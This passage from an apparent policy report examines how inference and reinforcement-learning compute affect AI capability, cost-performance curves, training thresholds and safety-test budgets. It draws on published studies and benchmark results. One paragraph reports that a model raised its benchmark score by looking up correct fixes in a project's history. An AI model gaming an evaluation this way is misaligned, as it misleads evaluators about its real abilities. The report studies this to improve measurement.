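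Extra inference compute can go into one long attempt or many separate ones. In a long attempt, the model writes down intermediate results and builds on them, so it is not limited to what it can compute in a single pass. It can also check its answers and try another approach when it finds a mistake. Developers now offer an "effort" setting to control this, with levels such as low, high and max.

Separate attempts give the model more chances. If each succeeds with probability *p* and they are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

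1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 44. Someone or something still has to recognise the correct answer. A program can do this for code that must pass a test. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer, which doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

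In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two approaches at equal total budgets. Separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests. They helped least on tasks where a model changes files or programs as it works, probably because each new attempt has to repeat the early stages.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit any number of answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without it.

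### Exchange rates between inference and training

If using *m* times as much inference compute improves a score as much as multiplying training compute by *m^r*, the exponent *r* is the exchange rate between the two. Forethought's rule of thumb sets *r* at 0.7, so a sevenfold increase in inference compute would be equivalent to about a fourfold increase in training compute, which was the size of Anthropic's old gate.

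*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives separate rates for different kinds of task. Increasing inference compute by two to three orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 to 1,000) usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute. For mathematics and coding, an increase of five to six orders of magnitude saves three to four. In one example, a mathematics test where the system picks the best of many sampled answers, ten times as many samples improved the score as much as five times the training compute, which is again an *r* of 0.7.

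Toby Ord, who proposed the rule, later gave a range instead of a single figure. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he estimates that using 10 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute, and adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

These estimates are not independent, because they all draw on a 2023 review for Epoch AI by Villalobos and David Atkinson, which predates reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a newer test by grouping published results by training compute. On a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300.

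| Source | Extra inference | Equivalent increase in training compute | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 10× | 5× | 0.7 |
| Ord, October 2025 | 10× | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100–1,000× | About 100× | 0.7–1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× | 0.6–0.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 14–25× as many tokens | 10× | 0.7–0.9 |

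The last row has a range because Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, while the token counts differ by only 14-fold. The comparison also averages the ten best models at each budget, and those models differ in age and training method as well as compute.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If both groups had balanced model size and training data in the standard way, the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about a third of the size. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take less than five times as many operations, so inference would be a better substitute for training than the table suggests.

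Pistillo and Villalobos expect performance on most tasks to level off after inference compute has grown by two or three orders of magnitude. More tokens can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and more attempts don't help if each has practically no chance of success. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year examined, although on most tests newer models' scores peaked at higher token counts.

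The model's size and the task both affect how much extra thinking helps. OpenAI released two models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and trained the larger with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

### Consequences for training thresholds

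These exchange rates imply that extra inference can make a model below a legal threshold perform like one above it. Forethought's essay adds that someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on only a few important tasks and "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model".

Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count unusually high inference toward the threshold. In their illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per request instead of 10¹¹. They treat this as worth two orders of training compute, so the model counts as 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds the European threshold. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

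Ord objects that such a rule would depend on how people use a model. He argues that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and that regulating dangerous uses is harder. One alternative he discusses is a lower training threshold for any model whose post-training lets it benefit from large amounts of inference, though he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds remain useful, because models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget and diminishing returns limit how far a small model can improve. However, Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate between training and inference compute is almost the same as Ord's, so they disagree mainly about how far inference can raise a small model's performance. Pistillo and Villalobos's figures imply that inference could raise a 10²⁴ FLOP model to about the level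 of a 10²⁶ FLOP model on most tasks, and of a 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP model in mathematics and coding. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European threshold. A model below the threshold might therefore be dangerous, especially if used for hacking, where an attacker can check whether an attempt worked.

### Building a cost-performance curve

A cost-performance curve shows what a system can do at each budget. To build one, a tester:

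1. runs the system on the same tasks at several budgets or effort settings;
2. plots the score at each setting against the average cost per task;
3. removes every point that another setting beats or equals for the same cost or less.

The remaining points form the Pareto frontier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives real numbers. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on puzzles people find easy, ran Astra at six effort levels on the games described earlier. It used two pieces of surrounding software: the standard one, which let the model keep only its own notes, and another that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The costs are for the whole set of games.

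| Effort | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, max effort scored highest and cost the least, so it is the only point on the frontier. In the other column, the frontier has two points, max at 98.6 percent and high at 99.9 percent. All the others cost more and scored lower than max.

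More thinking can save money because an agent that thinks less may take more steps. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) compared effort settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, and made 21.5 model calls per task instead of 5.4. An effort label is therefore a poor substitute for measured cost.

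Some frontiers also include mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent scores 40 percent at $1 per task and another scores 80 percent at $5. A user who sends half the tasks to each averages 60 percent at $3 per task, so an agent that scores 55 percent at $3 drops off the frontier. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this reasoning to connect the best points with straight lines. This method suits a company with thousands of routine tasks better than a safety tester who wants to know whether a system can complete one difficult task.

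### Two ways to measure a step between curves

Let *S*(*c*) be a system's score at cost *c*, and *c*(*s*) the lowest cost at which it reaches score *s*. A step from an old system to a new one can then mean a higher score at equal cost,

*S*_new(*c*) − *S*_old(*c*),

or a lower cost at equal score,

*c*_old(*s*) / *c*_new(*s*).

These can give different answers about which of two steps is larger. Suppose a developer has system A and is considering possible successors B and C.

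| Cost per task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| $5 | 41% | 53% | 50% |
| $10 | 50% | 54% | 65% |
| $100 | 54% | 55% | 80% |

At $10 per task, B improves on A by 4 points and C by 15, so C is the larger step. But reaching 50 percent costs $10 with A, $1 with B and $5 with C. By that measure B is the larger step, because it cuts the cost tenfold while C halves it.

The reason is the slope of each new curve. If a system gains *q* points for every tenfold increase in cost, an improvement of *d* points equals a cost reduction by a factor of 10^(*d*/*q*). B's curve rises only 4 points between $1 and $10, so a 4-point gain equals a tenfold saving. C's curve is much steeper between $5 and $10, so a 15-point gain equals only a twofold saving.

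The answer also depends on where one compares the curves. At $1 per task, B scores 30 points higher than A, while C scores no higher than A. At a target of 54 percent, C's saving is about 17-fold and B's is still tenfold. Above 54 percent, C's saving can't be calculated, because A doesn't exceed that score at any budget in the table.

For a safety plan, C is the more worrying successor if someone can spend $100 on a task, because it can do things that A could not do at any tested price. B can do little that A could not, but ten times as many people could afford what A already did, or the same developer could run ten times as many copies. A gate that used only one of these measures could miss one of the two kinds of step, so it should use both and compare the curves at several points.

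One model often matches another's score at lower cost. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 21 percent on an early ARC Prize test for about five cents per task, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per task, roughly 220 times as much, for a similar score.

Once systems approach a perfect score, only cost can still show a step. In November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had 98.5 percent on that same test, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Reaching 98.5 percent at a lower cost would be an improvement, but it would not show whether the new model could solve harder problems.

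### Curves from ARC Prize and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Large inference budgets became well known in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two settings that OpenAI requested. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 unpublished puzzles. With 1,024 samples, using about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

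The extra compute removed almost half of the remaining errors, but the gain was only about 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize had recorded 5 percent for GPT-4o earlier that year, so most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 appeared at the smaller budget. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The o3 it later released was a different model, so the preview's two results belong to the curve of a system that customers never received. The Decoder reports that the released version scored only 41 percent at its low setting.

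ARC Prize responded to the test by requiring cost figures alongside scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), at Princeton University and elsewhere, applied the same principle to agents in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Higher spending often improved results only slightly. On average, less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on it for seven. In later results from Princeton University's *HAL*, two agents tied at 9.2 percent on a scientific programming test, though one cost $1.74 and the other $111.

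Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings of the same model in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is limited evidence against long thinking, because the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues' tests allow up to 16,000 tokens for each call to the model and millions for the whole task.

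The leaderboard has since added newer models, with mixed results. On GAIA's web-research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.9 percent with high reasoning and 74.5 percent without high reasoning, at almost the same cost. On a small set of software repairs, it scored 72 percent with high reasoning instead of 68, and cost less. Princeton University's team has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

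In more recent experiments too, a model at higher effort solved some new tasks but failed others it had solved at lower effort. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 command-line tasks. Moving from high to extra-high effort gained five tasks but lost eight, so the total solved fell from 76 to 73. They ran each task only once at each setting, and a separate check with four runs per task found losses at about the rate chance would produce. A small change between two effort levels may therefore be noise, and this one doesn't establish that more thinking made the model worse.

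Some apparent gains from effort also came from looking up answers rather than from better problem-solving. In one software-repair benchmark, the project's history sometimes contained the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at the highest setting fell from 77 to 59 percent. A cost-performance curve from the original test would have overstated how much longer thinking improved the model's ability to repair software.

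*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery (2026)* also found that, for two coding agents, higher cost did not consistently go with better results, with one clear exception. The choice of tasks partly explains such findings. More effort can't raise the score on tasks a model already solves, and Sun and colleagues found that the highest effort setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on such tasks.

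A curve can also come from ordinary use. Arena (2026), a company that ranks models from users' sessions, plots improvement on real agent tasks against cost per task. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was at the expensive end of Arena's frontier, scoring +12.2 percent at $1.78 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored +10.9 percent at $1.38. These tasks reflect what customers want better than a benchmark does, but customers rarely spend nearly as much on a task as a determined attacker might.

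### Results at large token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues focused on the high-budget end of the curve, running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also reused AISI's results from two sets of hacking tests. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary.

The table shows how much the score rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the reported averages.

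| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest tested | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
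| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual maximum, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench scores had levelled off, since 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The top two rows are averages over models whose results differed widely, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems.

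These curves cannot fall, unlike those of Kapoor and Sun and their colleagues, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the condition without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Their method suits hacking, where one success may be enough, better than medical advice, where the patient needs to know which answer to believe.

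The comparison between generations matters most for measuring steps. On all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues could analyse this way, newer models solved tasks that earlier ones could not. They also solved tasks more consistently on five of the benchmarks, but more efficiently on only four. A test with a small budget would have missed many of the newly solvable tasks and so underestimated the step.

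AISI reports a similar pattern in hacking tests, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

Larger token budgets also increased the estimated length of task that models could complete. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80 percent time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one slightly weaker model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The gap between that model and the best models therefore grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio grew only from 3 to 3.5. How much the budget affects the gap thus depends on whether the gap is measured in hours or as a ratio.

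Across models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test.

### Prices, untested budgets and old models

Price is a poor measure of compute because it also includes the seller's profit and can change suddenly. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave ARC Prize's figure for the cheaper o3 run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772, although no one has repeated the run.

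The difference comes from the assumed price per token. The run used 111 million tokens, so the original figure implies about $60 per million and the current one about $600. ARC Prize first revised its estimates to match the price of o1-pro and later adopted o3-pro's price of $80 per million. The other rows in its table match the $80 price, but this one still seems to use the o1-pro price. At $80, the run would cost about $8,900.

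Counting tokens avoids some of this trouble and can change which model looks best. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on one of eight frontiers when they measured cost in dollars, but on three when they measured it in tokens. Tokens from models of different sizes still take different amounts of compute, though, and developers seldom disclose the sizes. A developer could report the number of operations for its own models. Outsiders would do best to publish both dollars and tokens, with the date of the prices.

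Every curve also ends at the largest budget tested. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude the most expensive o3 results. If the curve is still rising at its end, the final score is only a lower bound. AISI cites a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, in which a model was still making progress that earlier models could not after using up to a billion tokens. A plateau may not be final either, because a different scaffold, a longer time limit or better feedback can make the curve rise again.

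Falling prices cause a different problem because they move an old model's cost-performance curve without a new release. OpenAI's price for o3 has fallen by 80 percent since launch, so the same money buys five times as much inference. By Forethought's rule, that is worth about as much as tripling training compute. Another small price cut would take the equivalent increase past fourfold, but a fourfold gate that applies only to new models would not be triggered.

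The size of this effect is uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls 73-fold in a typical year. That figure combines price cuts with the arrival of cheaper models, and other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. The drop for one unchanged model is probably much smaller. To measure a change in the model with a cost-performance curve, a tester should use prices from the same date for the old and new systems. To measure what people can do with AI, the tester should let prices change.

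### The budget for a safety test

A safety test at an ordinary user's budget would underestimate the danger, since someone planning a crime may be willing to spend heavily on a single task. The largest budget tested should reflect what a well-funded attacker might pay while the model remains available, including after prices fall. If a developer expects to offer a model for two years and its price to fall fivefold each year, the developer should test with 25 times as many tokens as the attacker could afford at launch. A model that anyone can download can't be withdrawn, so no fixed allowance for falling prices covers the whole time it could be used.

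The length of the dangerous task is a second guide to how many tokens a test should allow. Across software and hacking tests, AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A 50-million-token limit would therefore be too small to show whether a system could complete a week-long attack, however many times the tester repeated the test.

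AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more compute stops helping a model solve harder tasks. To test whether a curve has nearly levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a gain per tenfold increase. If the result is below one percentage point, they call the remaining growth weak. This is a reasonable stopping rule for an average score, but a developer should be stricter about a dangerous skill, where one newly solved task may matter more than the average.

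Cost is not a strong reason for a large developer to use a smaller token budget. AISI's main set of hacking tests has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each task, at 50 million tokens per attempt, would take 17.75 billion tokens. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, which Kapoor and colleagues list as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, this would cost between about $22,000 and $178,000. Independent testers have less money, and Kapoor and colleagues skipped one model on one benchmark because they expected it to cost $20,000. Independent testers could use large budgets on only the hardest tasks, or forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, though AISI still considers the reliability of such forecasts an open question.

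Tests at smaller budgets are still needed, because they show what people with little money can do and how many copies a developer could afford to run. *The Inference Gap* warns that assessments at one fixed budget go out of date, and calls for safety evaluations that take the budget into account. For a gate, the tester should run the old and new systems at the same series of budgets and under the same rules for feedback and repeated attempts. Otherwise, a developer that gives the new model ten times as many tokens as the old one will measure a larger step than it took, and one that reuses an old limit may miss most of the step.

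## Experiments on reinforcement-learning compute and training environments

Models can use millions of tokens well largely because RL trained them to reason at length. This makes the effect of RL compute hard to separate from the effect of thinking time, and both effects depend on the tasks a model was trained on. Since 2025, a few research groups have run experiments that hold some of these inputs fixed while varying another.

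### What an RL run consumes

In each cycle of an RL run, the model makes several attempts at every task in a batch, a grader scores them, and the training software updates the weights. The run needs computing power for attempts and updates, a grader, a supply of environments, and machines to run the environments. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster that runs more than 10,000 containers (sealed-off spaces for running programs) at once.

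For a model that uses *P* weights per token, generating a token takes about 2*P* operations and training on it takes about 6*P*. If the model trains once on every attempt it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It usually takes more than a quarter of the time, because chips run inefficiently when generating tokens one at a time.

A FLOP count normally includes the compute used for the model's attempts at tasks and for updates to its weights. It often leaves out the grading model, and it doesn't include the work of people who design tasks or the ordinary processors that serve a web page or run a program's tests. Epoch AI excludes such supporting uses of compute from its own estimates. European law is broader, since a recital of the AI Act quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Running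 a grader seems to qualify, although the recital doesn't mention graders.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, published an unusually complete count. Their team at Thomson Reuters took Qwen3.5-397B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. During RL, a separate language model graded answers on its own set of chips. They followed the European Commission's method for each group of chips:

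FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × average utilisation

The grader's compute in the second RL stage is 32 × 494,208 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.56, or about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP.

| Part of Thomson-1.0-Large's training | Chips | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | 128 | 2.50 × 10²³ | 54% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 64 | 0.05 × 10²³ | 1% |
| RL, attempts and updates | 208, then 224 | 1.78 × 10²³ | 39% |
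| RL, grading model | 32 | 0.26 × 10²³ | 6% |

Leaving out the grader would have lowered the total by only 6 percent. The grader mattered more for the smaller Thomson model, where the same 32 grading chips served a smaller training cluster and accounted for a tenth of the total. These figures are approximate because Chen and colleagues estimated utilisation from the smaller model's training and assumed that the grading chips were as busy as the training chips. Within their stated margins, RL could be anywhere from a third to just over half of the large model's total.

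The table leaves out Alibaba's original pretraining. The Qwen model uses 17 billion weights per token, so if Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, pretraining took 6 × 17 billion × 30 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including it would lower RL's share of the total from 44 percent to 6 percent. All of Thomson's extra training would add 15 percent to the original compute. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider when the increase is one third, more than twice that amount.

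The average score across Chen and colleagues' benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, although the model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The gain in the average moved the model from roughly level with the frontier of November 2025 to ahead of several flagship models released up to seven months later. The final run cost less than $450,000. Development cost about $40 million, mostly for research, engineering and experiments that the team can reuse, and a FLOP count of the final run includes none of that work.

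### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, and after every 100 updates they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The average success rate, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

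*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*]

Here *C* is RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting success rate, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent, *B* is 1 and *C*_mid is 1,000 chip-hours. It scores 24 percent after 100 chip-hours, 40 percent after 1,000, 56 percent after 10,000 and just under 60 percent after 100,000. The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each and the third adds 3. A rule that required tests after every tenfold increase in RL compute would therefore allow steps of very different sizes, depending on the model's position on the curve.

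Khatri and colleagues found that some of the design choices they tested changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. The ceiling also rose with a better formula for turning grades into weight changes, larger batches, and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, though the larger batches and longer limit slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute.

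Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. For example, one method streamed each update to the chips generating the attempts, so they spent less time idle. The distinction between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is not absolute, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from their finished recipe, this mainly changed the speed and hardly moved the ceiling. The ceilings of three identical runs also varied by about two points either way.

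Not every gain can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute, because some changes raise the ceiling on performance. If the old method can never exceed 52 percent, no amount of RL compute will bring it to 61 percent, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. But the change that raises the ceiling, more precise arithmetic in one layer, adds almost no compute, so the step measured in FLOPs is practically zero.

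The curves did make good forecasts when extrapolated a short way. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. For the larger model, they predicted performance at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well, because most runs end long before the plateau. Forecasts from either curve were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to double an RL run, but it would be a poor guide to a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, for which RL compute grew more than tenfold.

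Both *A* and *C*_mid are also specific to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues usually used 48 problems per update, so a run reached the end of the collection after about 1,100 updates and started again. More compute meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling may partly reflect how much the model could learn from them.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In October 2025, Ord concluded from charts OpenAI had published about its own models that scores rose half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score in a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while about 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for o3 fitted this pattern, with scores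 rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord combined this with an estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a 100-fold increase in training compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase between successive generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He also argued that RL had helped mainly by making longer thinking useful. In one early comparison, RL somewhat improved answers of a given length, but more of the gain came from letting the model use about 30 times as many tokens.

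The early gains still added little to total training compute, because RL started from almost nothing. Ord illustrates this by suggesting that o1's total training compute may have been 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's 1.1 times, even though o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* adds that pretraining had grown little since GPT-4 (OpenAI quietly retired the larger GPT-4.5), so developers could not easily rely on it instead.

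The evidence for Ord's exchange rate is thin. It comes from a few charts of results from one company, OpenAI, mostly on competition mathematics, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from o1's compute axes. Readers also challenged his explanation, which was that RL gives a model far less information per operation than pretraining because a long attempt may earn only a single pass or fail. One reader replied that a constant disadvantage moves the whole curve sideways without making it less steep. Ord accepted that his explanation did not quite fit and suggested that growing answer length might be part of the cause. DeepSeek R1's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates.

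The same reader guessed that RL would eventually need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. Developers had been scaling RL compute faster than the supply of good tasks, so models may have been overfitting to the tasks they had. The difference between the two estimates matters for the earlier example, in which RL compute grows 20-fold and pretraining compute stays the same.

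| Increase in RL compute equivalent to 10× pretraining | What 20× RL is worth in pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1,000× (Ord) | 2.7× |
| 100× (reply, pessimistic end) | 4.5× |
| 32× (reply, optimistic end) | 7.4× |

A gate set at a fourfold increase, using a correct exchange rate, would detect the step if the reader's estimate is right but not if Ord's is. Epoch AI's figures for early reasoning models implied an even larger step, 16.5-fold, but those models were at the start of the curve, where gains took less compute.

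Another reply was that more inference can't fully replace RL if a model without the training levels off at a lower score however many tokens it uses. Khatri and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The score at which their model leveled off rose when they allowed longer answers, as Ord would expect. But the main runs also improved steadily under a fixed limit of about 12,000 thinking tokens, so the model did not need an ever higher limit to benefit from RL.

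Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5. Models have improved quickly since then, even some trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Either RL has scaled better than his charts suggested, or developers have found gains that RL compute doesn't measure.

### RL's share of training compute

Estimates of this share differ widely even for a well-documented model. Epoch AI puts the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of the pretraining compute, more than five times the 3.75 percent given by Khatri and colleagues. The lower figure appears to compare chip-hours, since it matches the ratio of 100,000 chip-hours of RL to about 2.7 million of pretraining. Counting operations instead would probably widen the disagreement, because chips tend to be less busy during RL. In Thomson's training, utilisation was 85 percent in the further pretraining and between 35 and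 56 percent in RL. If RL improved a model like R1-Zero as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have, each RL operation was worth 45 additional pretraining operations by Epoch AI's figure and 240 by Khatri and colleagues' figure.

The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) has grown. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that ratio.

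Public figures for 2026 come mostly from outside the leading companies. Thomson's 44 percent is the most detailed, though it covers only training done after Qwen was finished. Microsoft AI (2026) reports sustaining RL runs for thousands of updates on MAI-Thinking-1, a model that had seen no written examples of reasoning beforehand. Frontier developers usually keep the split between pretraining and RL compute confidential, so outsiders can't tell where a new model's extra FLOP went.

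### Environments at fixed compute

Some people expect better environments to produce a jump in capability. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes their argument that AI companies could not quickly obtain enough good environments, so they spent their growing RL budgets on poor ones, and that performance should rise sharply once they have good ones. The essay's title shows that its author is skeptical of this argument.

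*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much environments contribute when compute stays the same. One comparison used two training runs of the same 8-billion-weight model, with the same number of tokens and operations in each. The runs differed only in how they divided the budget among environments, tasks and repeated attempts, and in how much detail the grader gave. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

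The main experiments varied one input at a time over a 32-fold range. Runs with more environments or more tasks had the same number of attempts and updates as the others, so the model simply met each environment or task less often. He and colleagues converted success rates on held-out tests into a loss, *L* = −log(success rate), and fitted

*L* = *K* × *D*^(−*α*) + *L*∞,

where *D* is the amount of the input and *L*∞ is the loss that remains however much of it one adds. A larger *α* means a faster improvement.

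They also distinguished several meanings of "new environment". A new "world" is a different code repository, app or website. A new "structure" keeps the world but changes the tools, the rules or the form of the grader.

| What the developer adds | *α* | Fall in removable loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| New structures in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
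| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New starting states, nothing else changed | 0.07 | 5% |

For software tasks, He and colleagues compared training on 64 environments built from one repository with training on 64 built from eight, using the same compute. Success on repositories the models had not seen rose from 18.0 percent with one repository to 26.1 percent with eight. Counting FLOPs or environments would not distinguish the two runs.

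The effects of these inputs also depend on one another. Adding tasks hardly helped when there were few environments, so a developer who keeps writing tasks for the same few environments will soon stop seeing gains.

The effect was still modest when He and colleagues expressed it in compute. At their largest budget, they scored 51.3 percent by dividing the budget well between the inputs and 42.9 percent by spending nearly all of it on repeated attempts. The better division was worth about 1.7 times as much compute, well under a fourfold gate. At their smallest budgets, the two scores were within about a percentage point of each other.

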